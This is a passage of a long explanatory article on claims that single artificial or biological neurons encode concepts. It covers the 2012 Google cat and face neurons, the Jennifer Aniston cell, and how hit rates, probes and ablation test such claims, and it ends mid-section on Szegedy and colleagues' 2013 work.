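# Single neurons said to encode concepts: the cat neuron, the sentiment neuron and CLIP's multimodal neurons

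## What a single-neuron claim says and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small numerical units called neurons, after brain cells. Training, not a programmer, adjusts them all together until the network does its task well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, an individual neuron stands for. Sometimes they find one whose value rises when a particular concept appears in the input. Three such findings became widely known: a neuron for cat faces in a Google network (2012), one for the sentiment of product reviews in an OpenAI network (2017), and a set of neurons for people and ideas, including Spider-Man, in OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP (2021).

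People usually sum up a find like this by saying that the neuron "encodes" the concept. That can mean any of four things:

1. The neuron responds to the concept.
2. It responds to nothing else.
3. The network holds the information about the concept only in that neuron.
4. The network uses the neuron to do its work.

A neuron can respond to cats while the other three statements are false of it, so each statement needs its own evidence.

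### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, a negative total becomes zero. For example, a neuron might have three inputs with the weights 2, 1 and −3. If a picture supplies the inputs 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, the total is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is the neuron's activation for that picture. If another picture supplies 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the total is −2.2 and the activation is 0. The activation depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

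A layer is a group of neurons that process the output of the previous layer in parallel. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The first layer has 96 convolutional neurons, each of which repeats the same calculation on patches of 11 by 11 pixels, moving four pixels at a time across the picture. Such a neuron therefore has many values for one picture, and a common way to get a single number is to take the highest. Two layers near the end have 4,096 neurons each. The final layer has 1,000, one for each category that AlexNet can output. The designers assigned these categories, so finding a tiger-shark neuron in the final layer is not a discovery. Single-neuron claims are interesting when they concern the hidden layers before it, where nobody assigned meanings to the neurons.

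Now suppose that a hidden layer has three neurons, A, B and C, with these activations for four pictures:

| Picture | A | B | C | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Black cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Armchair | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold on A separates the cats from the rest, because the dog's value lies between those of the two cats. No threshold on B does either, because the armchair's value lies between them. But A + B is 4 for both cats and 2 for the dog and the armchair. Researchers call such a weighted sum a direction, because each picture is a point with three coordinates and the weights (1, 1, 0) define a line through that space. The cats lie further along this line than the other pictures. Neuron A on its own is the direction (1, 0, 0). A layer of 4,096 neurons has an unlimited number of directions, but only 4,096 of them correspond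 to single neurons, so if a human concept lines up with one of those, the match needs an explanation.

### Grandmother cells and the Jennifer Aniston cell

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing is older than any of these networks. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single cells at the top of the visual system represent whole faces and objects. The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, in which a neurosurgeon erases the concept of "mother" from a brain by destroying the several thousand cells that represent it, then moves on to grandmother cells. The term later came to mean a single cell that responds only to one person or object and, in the most extreme version, is the only cell that does so.

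Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) revived the idea in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, using recordings from eight hospital patients with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, to find where the seizures started. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell respond, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those people or things. A response counted only if the firing rose more than five standard deviations above the cell's baseline, with at least two spikes.

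Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture. About a third of the 993 were single cells, and the rest were mixed signals from several cells. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume, and her name written on the screen. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House.

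Such clear-cut cells were a minority. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 reacted consistently to different views of the same person or thing, and eight of those 51 did so for two different people or things. Only eight of the 132 responded to both a person and that person's written name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply single neurons "coding uniquely for discrete percepts". They had tested only a tiny part of what a patient can recognise, and finding effective pictures within half an hour suggested to them that each cell would respond to others too. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast.

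How many other things might such a cell respond to? Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made an estimate from 1,425 units in 11 patients. They defined the sparseness *a* as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that sets off a given cell. For a strict grandmother cell in someone who recognises *U* things, *a* is 1/*U*; in a fully distributed code it is one half. If responses are independent, the chance that a cell responds to exactly *s* out of *S* pictures is

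$$P(s \mid a) = \binom{S}{s}\, a^{s} (1-a)^{S-s}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the values of *a* that fit the recordings. Waydo and colleagues did this calculation for whole sessions, including cells that never responded, and got a mean of 0.54%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell responds to 50 to 150 of them. If the region has about a billion cells, each thing activates about five million of them.

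The same formula explains why a short session makes cells look like grandmother cells. With *a* at 0.54% and 88 pictures, 62% of cells would respond to nothing, 30% to exactly one picture and 8% to more than one. Of the cells that responded, nearly four in five would respond to only one picture, although each would also respond to dozens of pictures that weren't shown.

The 0.54% is a rough estimate. The true figure may be lower, because many cells near an electrode stay silent and are never counted, and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well. It may also be higher if some of the silent units that were counted serve another function; leaving out half of them raised the estimate to 0.9%. The model also predicts about 16 responding units in a typical session, but the recordings averaged about 8, a gap Waydo and colleagues attribute to sessions of varying size. Cells that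 differ in selectivity would produce the same gap, and Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, inferred two populations from the 2005 data: under about 5% of cells with a distributed code, and a much sparser group.

*Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried, 2008) argues that a fairly small assembly of cells responds to each concept and mostly stays quiet otherwise. One reason is that if only one cell in a billion responded to Jennifer Aniston, electrodes that pick up a few dozen cells would practically never find it, so there must be many such cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2015) treats a one-to-one match between cell and concept as the extreme case.

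The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers was still defending grandmother cells in 2009. Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that his view of what a distributed code can look like was too narrow. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), Quian Quiroga and Kreiman suggested measuring sparseness instead of arguing over labels, since the labels mark points on one continuum. That seems right, and it applies equally to artificial networks.

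Machine-learning researchers knew this literature. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* that the work that produced the cat neuron was partly inspired by "grandmother neurons". The contributor notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credit one co-author with the comparison to brain cells that frames the article on CLIP.

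### Counting hits and false alarms

To check whether a neuron responds to cats, one runs the network on many labelled pictures and counts how many cat pictures and how many other pictures push the neuron's activation above a chosen threshold. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of cat pictures that do so, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures that do. Precision is the share of the pictures above the threshold that show cats.

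Precision depends on how common cats are in the test set, and it can be low even when the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. If 1,000 of a million pictures show cats, a neuron with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will exceed the threshold on 800 cat pictures and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 800 of those 10,790 pictures show cats, so precision is about 7%.

A very high threshold can mislead in the other direction. Gale and colleagues describe a popular method of looking only at the 60 pictures that activate a neuron most. If 50 of them show lamps, precision is 0.83, and the neuron seems to be a lamp detector. But if the dataset has 720 lamp pictures, about the average per category in Gale and colleagues' AlexNet data, those 50 are a hit rate of 7%. The top 60 pictures don't show how the neuron responds to the other 670 lamps.

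Quian Quiroga and colleagues avoided choosing a single threshold by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold and measuring the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates all pictures of the person from all other pictures; a randomly chosen set of pictures gives about 0.5. The area was 1.00 for the Aniston cell and 0.99 for the Halle Berry cell, and the median for the 51 consistent units was 0.94.

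Even a perfect score covers only the pictures in the test. The claim that a neuron "responds to nothing else" is about every possible input, so no finite test can prove it, but a single clear counterexample refutes it. Artificial networks can be tested on far more inputs than brains can. Gale and colleagues could run about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, whereas the Aniston cell was tested on 80 pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues' strictest standard, localist selectivity, requires every picture in a category to activate the neuron more than every picture outside it. A neuron that met this standard could still respond to something missing from the dataset, and many neurons in trained networks do respond to several unrelated things.

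Counting doesn't settle what the neuron responds to, because a neuron that responds to fur would also score well on photographs of cats. To rule this out, researchers can vary the inputs until they share only the concept, as with the drawing and written name of Halle Berry. Most selective cells in the brain don't respond to such varied inputs. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a more recent patient study, found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 of them also responded to the matching written name.

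Neuroscientists still disagree on this point. In 2025 Cao and colleagues proposed that some of these cells respond to the visual features of faces, so a cell may respond to two people because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted any response at least two standard deviations above baseline. They add that the reported delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but two standard deviations is a much lower threshold than the five he used in 2005, so it counts more chance responses.

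### Probes, ablation and clamping

To test whether the information is only in neuron A, researchers usually fit a linear probe to every other neuron in the layer. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the neurons' activations as inputs and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers fit one weight per neuron and a threshold on labelled examples, then check the probe on new ones. In the toy layer above, a probe without A can still separate the cats perfectly by using B + C, because C has the same values as A. Without both A and C, the best threshold on B classifies three of the four pictures correctly.

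In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach with brain recordings. They trained classifiers on the joint activity of 4,917 units in 25 patients, who looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. The classifiers could identify the category of pictures they had not been trained on. The joint activity therefore carried information about the category, whatever any individual cell responded to.

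A probe shows what information can be read from a layer, but the network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene while the network runs. The standard method is ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0 for every input. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset, which removes information about the particular input but keeps the activation at a typical value. Clamping holds the activation at a chosen value, often a high one, to test whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

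Suppose that the next layer of the toy network adds A and B, ignores C, and outputs "cat" when the sum exceeds 3. Setting A to zero makes the four sums 1, 3, 0 and 2, so the network misses both cats. Mean ablation sets A to its average, 1.5, which makes the sums 2.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The network then identifies the black cat, misses the tabby and misclassifies the armchair as a cat. Clamping A at 4 makes the output "cat" for all four pictures, and ablating C has no effect on the output.

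The replacement value can matter a great deal in real networks. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons (the neurons in the part of the model that moves information between words) from the language model Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% with zero ablation and 50% with mean ablation, but to between 18% and 27% when the replacements were activations from random inputs. In an image model, zero and mean ablation did the same damage. The researchers explain the differences by two effects that add up: the network loses the neuron's information, and it also receives a value that may be unusual for that neuron, which acts as noise. Most of the neurons they studied have activations centred on zero, so zero is a mild replacement. For a neuron that normally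 sits far from zero, zero ablation may do harm that has little to do with the concept. The average can also be an unusual value if the neuron has two usual values and the average falls between them.

Only a crude version of this test is possible in brains. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. So the Aniston cell is probably not what lets a patient see Jennifer Aniston. The researchers think such cells help store memories.

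People use "removing the neuron" to mean both deleting it inside a running network and leaving it out of a retrained probe, so the two are easy to confuse. In the toy example they give opposite results. Zero ablation of A makes the network miss both cats, because the next layer has fixed weights and cannot switch to C. A probe retrained without A still detects both, because it can use C. The network therefore depends on A, even though the information also exists elsewhere. Training a probe on all the neurons and then setting one of its weights to zero without refitting tests how much the probe relies on that neuron, and reveals little about the network. If the next layer did use both A and C, deleting A alone might change the output very little even though the network used A all the time. A report that "removing the neuron" made little difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing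 what the researchers removed it from and whether they retrained anything afterwards.

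## The face and cat neurons of 2012

Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled pictures. In 2012 researchers usually built face detectors from large collections of pictures labelled as containing faces, often with a box drawn around each face. Methods that learned from unlabelled pictures had mostly produced neurons that detected edges and blobs. One earlier group did get a face detector, but they trained on aligned pictures from a single category, so people had already done part of the sorting. Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks and datasets were too small. They argued that if a larger network developed a face neuron on its own, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together by seeing many of them, without supervision or rewards.

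The cat neuron was a follow-up to this work. The researchers ran most of their control experiments on the face neuron, so there is much less evidence for the cat neuron.

### How the network worked

The network was trained on colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Each frame passes through three successive stages, and every stage applies filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation, in that order.

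In the filtering step, each neuron computes a weighted sum over a patch of 18 by 18 pixels. In the first stage it has 972 inputs, because every pixel has three colour values. Negative sums stay negative. Each neuron works at only one position and has its own weights, whereas AlexNet's convolutional neurons repeat one calculation across the whole picture. Le and colleagues thought that separate weights would let the network learn to tolerate changes other than shifts. Separate weights also make the network very large.

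In the pooling step, each neuron squares the outputs of a 5 by 5 block of neighbouring filter neurons, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If two filters in the block output 3 and 4 and the rest output 0, the pooling neuron outputs √(9 + 16) = 5. If the picture moves slightly, so that two other filters in the block output 3 and 4 instead, the result is still 5. The output therefore shows that something in the block responded, but not exactly where.

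Contrast normalisation subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding values from each value, then divides the result by a measure of local activity. A strong response stands out more if the responses around it are weak. Because of the subtraction, a neuron's final activation can be negative. The results become the input to the next stage. The network has three stages of three steps each, for a total of nine layers.

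Training adjusts the filter weights to minimise this quantity in each stage:

$$\sum_{x}\Big(\lVert x-W_2 z\rVert^2+\lambda\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_k)\Big),\qquad z=W_1^{T}x,\qquad p_j=\sqrt{\epsilon+\sum_{f\in B_j}z_f^2}$$

Here *x* is one input to the stage, *W*₁ holds the filter weights and *z* is the list of filter outputs. *W*₂ is a second set of weights used to reconstruct the input from *z*. The first term is the squared error of that reconstruction, so it favors filters that preserve information about the picture. The second term adds up the outputs *p*₁ to *p*ₖ of the *k* pooling neurons. *B*ⱼ is the block of filters that feeds pooling neuron *j* and stays fixed during training, and ε is a small constant. λ controls how much the second term counts, and Le and colleagues set it to 0.1.

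The second term penalises activity less when it is concentrated in fewer blocks. Two filters that output 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they belong to the same block (ignoring ε), and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different blocks. Training therefore tends to put filters that respond to the same pictures into the same block, and to leave most pooling neurons near zero for any one picture. The formula doesn't refer to faces or cats, but it penalises individual neurons rather than arbitrary directions, which is one possible reason why a concept might line up with a single neuron in this network. Le and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

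The researchers trained all three stages together, minimising the sum of the three objectives. The network had about a billion adjustable weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. No single computer could hold it, so they spread each copy over 169 machines. Five copies each worked through a fifth of the pictures and exchanged weight updates through central servers without waiting for one another. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores according to the paper, but a week according to Le and colleagues' conference slides.

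### The search for a face neuron

The trained network had no output labelled "face", so the researchers had to look for a face neuron. They ran 37,000 test pictures through the network and recorded every neuron's activations. Of these pictures, 13,026 were photographs from a public collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the other 23,974 were "distractors" drawn at random from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories.

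For each neuron, Le and colleagues placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation. At each threshold, they counted any activation above it as "face" and calculated the neuron's accuracy, the share of all test pictures it classified correctly. A neuron's score was its highest accuracy across the 20 thresholds. For the network, they reported the score of its best neuron.

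That neuron reached 81.7%. The figure needs a baseline, because a rule that answers "no face" for every picture is right 64.8% of the time. The researchers later repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, with test sets in about the same proportions:

| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before any training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
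| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about some of these numbers, also giving 76.8% for the body neuron, 74.6% for the cat neuron and 67.2% for the best cat filter. These differences don't affect the overall conclusion.

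The "best linear filter" is a tough baseline because it is the most accurate of 100,000 templates, each a random patch cut from the training pictures. The researchers measured each template's similarity to every test picture and tried 20 thresholds on that similarity. For faces, the best template scores 9.2 points above the always-no rule, more than half of the face neuron's lead of 16.9 points. For cats, it scores only 3.0 points above the rule, against 10.0 for the cat neuron. A fixed template apparently works better for faces than for cats, so simple matching can account for less of the cat neuron's score, even though that score is lower than the face neuron's.

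Other methods of learning from unlabelled pictures also did worse than the full network. Two more conventional autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) and a clustering method scored 70.9% to 72.5% on faces and 67.5% to 68.5% on cats. But Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, got face-sensitive features from a simpler system based on clustering, so a face detector doesn't require such a large network.

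### What the face experiments established

In the most informative control, Le and colleagues ran a standard face-detection program over the training pictures, removed every picture in which it found a face, and repeated the training and the search. The best neuron now scored 72.5%, slightly below the best linear filter. The original face neuron therefore depended on faces in the training pictures, and was not something that any network of this size would contain by luck. Not many faces were needed, since the program found them in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches from the original training set.

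However, 72.5% is still 7.7 points above the always-no rule, so a network trained on few faces, or none, contained a neuron that partly separated the face photographs from the distractors. Perhaps the program missed many faces, such as those in profile, and the network learned from them. Or perhaps the neuron responded to something else the face photographs shared, like skin colours or a large rounded shape in the middle. If so, the original face neuron could have benefited from the same cues, and only the difference between 72.5% and 81.7% clearly comes from learning about faces.

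Le and colleagues also looked at what excited the face neuron most. They collected the 48 test pictures with the highest activations. They then searched for an artificial picture *x* that maximises the neuron's activation *f*(*x*), adjusting the pixels step by step while holding the picture's overall size as a vector fixed:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|_2=1$$

Without that limit, the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The result looked like a face. The researchers took both exercises to confirm that the neuron had learned the concept. The exercises show that a face is among the things that excite the neuron most but, like the top 60 pictures of the lamp neuron, they leave its hit rate unknown.

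Le and colleagues also tested whether the neuron still responds when a face moves, changes size or turns. They shifted and resized ten face pictures, and used ten sequences of photographs in which a person's head turns by up to 90 degrees. The slides show shifts of up to 20 pixels and sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original. The researchers plotted the average response over the ten faces and concluded that the neuron was robust to all these changes. This is evidence against the neuron being just a fixed template. But ten faces are a small sample, and an average can hide individual faces that the neuron stops responding to. The researchers also didn't report whether distractors set off the neuron more often when they were shifted or resized.

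They reported neither the rotation test nor a "training without cats" experiment for the cat neuron.

### What 74.8% means for cats

Le and colleagues tested the neurons on cats because body parts and pets were the most common objects they saw in the YouTube frames. They used 10,000 cat pictures from a dataset made for detecting cat heads, and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. The best neuron's accuracy was 74.8%. This figure counts both the cats it recognised and the other pictures for which it correctly stayed below its threshold, so it doesn't mean that the neuron recognised three out of four cats.

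The number of correct answers is 74.8% of 28,409, or about 21,250. It consists of the hits plus the distractors that didn't cause a false alarm:

$$\text{hits} + (18{,}409 - \text{false alarms}) \approx 21{,}250$$

Hits therefore exceed false alarms by about 2,841. Many combinations of hits and false alarms have this difference, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't determine either count. Le and colleagues published histograms of the neuron's activations for cats and distractors but didn't state a hit rate.

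To get a sense of the scale, assume that the neuron caught half the cats. It then had 5,000 hits and about 2,159 false alarms, which is 12% of the distractors. Of the 7,159 pictures above the threshold, about 70% showed cats. The 50% is only an assumption, so here is the same calculation for other hit rates. The last column applies the hit rate and false-alarm rate to a collection in which 1% of the pictures show cats:

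| Assumed hit rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test set | Precision if 1% are cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 159 | 0.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 2,159 | 12% | 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 5,159 | 28% | 61% | 3% |

The last two columns differ so much because cats make up more than a third of the test set.

Whichever row is closest to the truth, the neuron was a weak cat detector, because it either missed most of the cats or also responded to a large share of the other pictures. The face neuron was much better. If we again assume that it caught half its targets, its 81.7% accuracy implies 258 false alarms, about 1% of the distractors.

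A few of the cat neuron's false positives may have been correct, because a random sample of ImageNet will include some cats. A threshold between the 20 tested might also have given a slightly higher score. Even allowing for both, the neuron's score of 74.8% would not rise enough to make it a reliable cat detector.

### Selection and the sources of the pictures

Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and the best threshold using the same pictures on which they measured its accuracy. Researchers normally choose on one set of pictures and measure on another, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

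With 28,409 test pictures, though, luck can't have added much to the cat neuron's score. Random variation in accuracy on a test this size has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, so the luckiest of a million useless neurons would gain little more than one point. The cat neuron was ten points above the always-no rule. The baselines also benefited from selection. When the researchers searched the same network in the same way before training, the best neuron scored only 66.0% on cats.

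A bigger worry is that a search over many neurons will pick the one that best separates the two groups of pictures, and that neuron may be responding to something other than the intended concept. The faces and the cats came from special collections, while their distractors came from ImageNet. If the cat pictures tended to be closer up or have plainer backgrounds, a neuron that responded to those properties would score well without responding to cats. Testing on more pictures from the same sources wouldn't help, because they would differ in the same way.

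The human-body test doesn't have this problem, because Le and colleagues took both the bodies and the distractors from a single benchmark for detecting pedestrians, all in black and white. The best neuron still scored 76.7%, against 68.1% for the best linear filter. This makes it less likely that the accuracy of the network's other detectors comes entirely from differences between collections, but it doesn't rule that out for the cat neuron. Pedestrians are also upright, so a neuron that responds to upright shapes might do quite well on the test.

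Random distractors are also easy because few of them look much like a cat's face. A test with dogs, foxes and rabbits, photographed in the same style as the cats, would show whether the neuron responds to cats or to furry faces in general. Without such a comparison, "cat neuron" is a label for the group of pictures the researchers tested it on.

### Was the information elsewhere, and did the network use the neuron?

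Le and colleagues didn't test whether other neurons also held information about cats. They reported only the best neuron for each concept and didn't fit a probe to the rest of the layer. Jeff Dean, the Google engineer who led the project with the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng, guessed that the network had other neurons for side views of cats (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, New York Times). His guess suggests that the famous neuron covers cats seen from the front and that other neurons cover the other views.

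There was no ablation either, and a useful one would have been hard to design for the network trained on YouTube. Ablation can show whether a network relies on a neuron only if something else in the network uses that neuron's activation. The best neurons were in the top layer, so no later layer used their values. The reconstruction in the training objective is computed from the filter outputs, before pooling, so setting the cat neuron to zero would not have changed the reconstruction.

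Le and colleagues also built a network to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. They started from weights learned on unlabelled pictures from YouTube and ImageNet, added an output for each category, and then trained the whole network on labelled pictures. With about 22,000 categories, it reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and less than 0.005% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives the gain over the earlier result as a 70% relative improvement.

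The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and saw only labelled pictures. So about 4.3 of the 6.5 points gained over the earlier record came without unlabelled training, which added the other 2.2. Unlabelled training helped more in a smaller version of the task, with about 10,000 categories, where it raised the network's score from 16.1% to 19.2%. The previous record was 16.7%. The researchers didn't remove the cat neuron, or any other, to see which of the learned features were responsible for these gains. The later training on labelled pictures also changed the weights throughout the network, so a neuron that had responded to cats may have responded differently afterwards.

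### How faces became cats in the press

Le and colleagues ask in their abstract whether it is possible to learn a face detector from unlabelled pictures, and mention cat faces in one sentence, alongside human bodies. Most people heard mainly about the cats. Markoff's article, on the front business page of the New York Times in June 2012, has cats in its headline and opening and mentions human faces only in passing. Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012), describes the cat neuron without giving its accuracy and doesn't mention faces. The Los Angeles Times' *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* adds near the end that the computer had also learned to recognise faces and body parts.

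Reporters also credited the whole system with what one neuron did. Markoff wrote that the network "taught itself to recognize cats". Without labels, it had learned weights that made one neuron tend to respond to cat faces, but it had no output for "cat" and no way to indicate that a picture showed one. The researchers connected the neuron to cats using 10,000 cat pictures that other people had labelled. Dean told Markoff that the network had "basically invented the concept of a cat". Nobody labelled a cat for it during training, but a neuron with an accuracy ten points above the always-no rule falls far short of the concept of cats that people have.

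Markoff wrote that the "Google brain assembled" the picture of a cat that illustrated the result, using general features it had learned from millions of images. The researchers produced the corresponding picture in the paper by searching for an input that excites the chosen neuron. The network had not been producing pictures of cats before this search.

Journalists who gave accuracy figures tended to leave out the context needed to understand them. In her *Wired* article, *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, Clark reported the 81.7%, 76.7% and 74.8% without the 64.8% that comes from always answering "no". She also wrote that the network still recognised objects against "backgrounds designed to disorientate". The paper describes no such experiment, and the phrase may come from a misunderstanding of "distractors", which are pictures of other things.

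Accounts of the work then confused the ImageNet result with the cat neuron. Markoff wrote that the system had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts on 20,000 kinds of object, though accuracy had risen from 9.3% to 15.8%, an increase of 70%. According to Datamation's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, a short summary of his article, the network had taught itself to recognise cats and 19,999 other things "with surprising accuracy". The network was wrong about 84% of the time, and it had learned the categories from labelled pictures. Dean and Ng attributed the 70% improvement to vast amounts of unlabelled data, although in the paper's own comparison most of the improvement remains without training on unlabelled data.

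Ng was more careful about other things, telling Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to synapses was a "loose and frankly awful analogy" and that he doubted the field had the right algorithm yet. In an NPR interview, transcribed in Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), he said that the point had never been to find a cat, and that cats were one thing the team happened to look for. Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* quoted this in October 2012 to correct reports that the researchers had taught a computer to recognise cats. Vanhoucke (2012) had already joked about the point of building "a gigantic cat detector" in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a post on Google's research blog.

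But in the same NPR interview Ng made the strongest claim about the neuron, saying that the team had looked for one with a strong reaction "only to a picture of a cat" and had found it. The published numbers don't support the word "only". At the best of the 20 thresholds the researchers tested, the neuron misclassified more than 7,000 of the 28,409 test pictures. Any of those thresholds low enough to catch even half of the cats would also have let through at least 2,000 pictures of something else.

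## Later checks on object detectors in image networks

### Rebuilding the network more cheaply

Two follow-up papers tested whether a face neuron requires the specific network, or the thousand machines, that Le and colleagues used. Ng co-wrote both papers, and Le advised on the second, so neither is an independent replication. But both teams wrote new software, collected new pictures from YouTube and trained their networks differently.

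Coates, Karpathy and Ng replaced most of the original method with clustering. They randomly sampled 57 million grey patches of 32 by 32 pixels from the thumbnails of 1.4 million videos. Their algorithm learns a list of templates and approximates each input by a scaled copy of one template, adjusting the templates to reduce the error. Each template serves as a neuron whose output depends on how well the input matches the template. A second algorithm groups similar templates, and a pooling neuron outputs the highest value in its group. The researchers applied both steps twice, which produced 150,000 template neurons in the upper level. Training took three days on 240 processor cores, compared with 16,000 cores for the original network.

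The researchers looked only for faces. For each neuron, they plotted precision against hit rate at every threshold and measured the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100%, and a useless one scores about the share of faces in the test set, which was low. The best neuron scored 86%. A linear classifier trained on labelled faces scored 77%, and the best template learned directly from whole patches scored 64%, even though they gave that method a collection with more faces. These scores aren't comparable with the 81.7% from 2012, which is an accuracy rather than an area under a curve.

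The experiment answers the objection that a network trained on whole video frames gets some help from the person filming, who usually points the camera so that the subject fills much of the frame. Coates, Karpathy and Ng estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of their random patches contained a well-framed face, but the network still developed face neurons. Several neurons held information about faces, each tuned to faces at a particular position and size. A pooling neuron that combined a group of them covered many more positions and sizes and scored 80%.

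The second team kept the original design. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a nine-layer network with 1.8 billion filter weights on three machines, each with four graphics processors. (The title refers to ordinary hardware that anyone can buy.) They used slightly larger filters than Le and colleagues and trained the three stages one after another instead of together. They also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines. To make their accuracy figures comparable with those of 2012, they weighted the test pictures so that the targets made up about the same share as before:

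| Test | Answering "no" every time | Best neuron, 2012 | Best neuron, 1.8 billion weights | Best neuron, 11 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 64.7% | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

(The always-no figure was 64.8% in 2012. The 2013 test used upper bodies.)

The face neuron replicated well. We can even put a lower limit on its hit rate. If *p* is the share of faces in the test, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the neuron's lead over the always-no rule is

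$$\text{lead} = p\,h-(1-p)\,f$$

Since *f* can't be negative, *h* must be at least the lead divided by *p*. For the 1.8-billion-weight network, this is 23.5 points divided by 35.3%, so the neuron caught at least 67% of the faces at its best threshold. The same calculation gives a minimum of 48% for the 2012 face neuron.

For cats, the lower limit is only 24% in the new network. If the neuron responded to half the cats, it also responded to about 14% of the other pictures. The replication therefore confirms that training on YouTube pictures produces a neuron that favours cats but detects them poorly. Training was clearly responsible for the limited selectivity, because the best neuron in an untrained network scored 64.8% on all three tests, just 0.1 points above the always-no rule.

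Making the network six times larger lowered all three scores. This surprised Coates and colleagues, and extensive tuning recovered only a little of the loss. Le and colleagues had suspected that earlier methods failed because the networks were too small, but these results suggest that at some point size stopped being the main obstacle. The comparisons for cats and bodies are looser than the one for faces, because Coates and colleagues give the source of their test pictures only for faces.

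### Do single neurons matter more than random directions?

All these searches assumed that single neurons were the right place to look. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned that assumption. Researchers had often interpreted a neuron by collecting the pictures that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. If φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for picture *x*, this means finding the pictures with the highest values of

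$$\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$$

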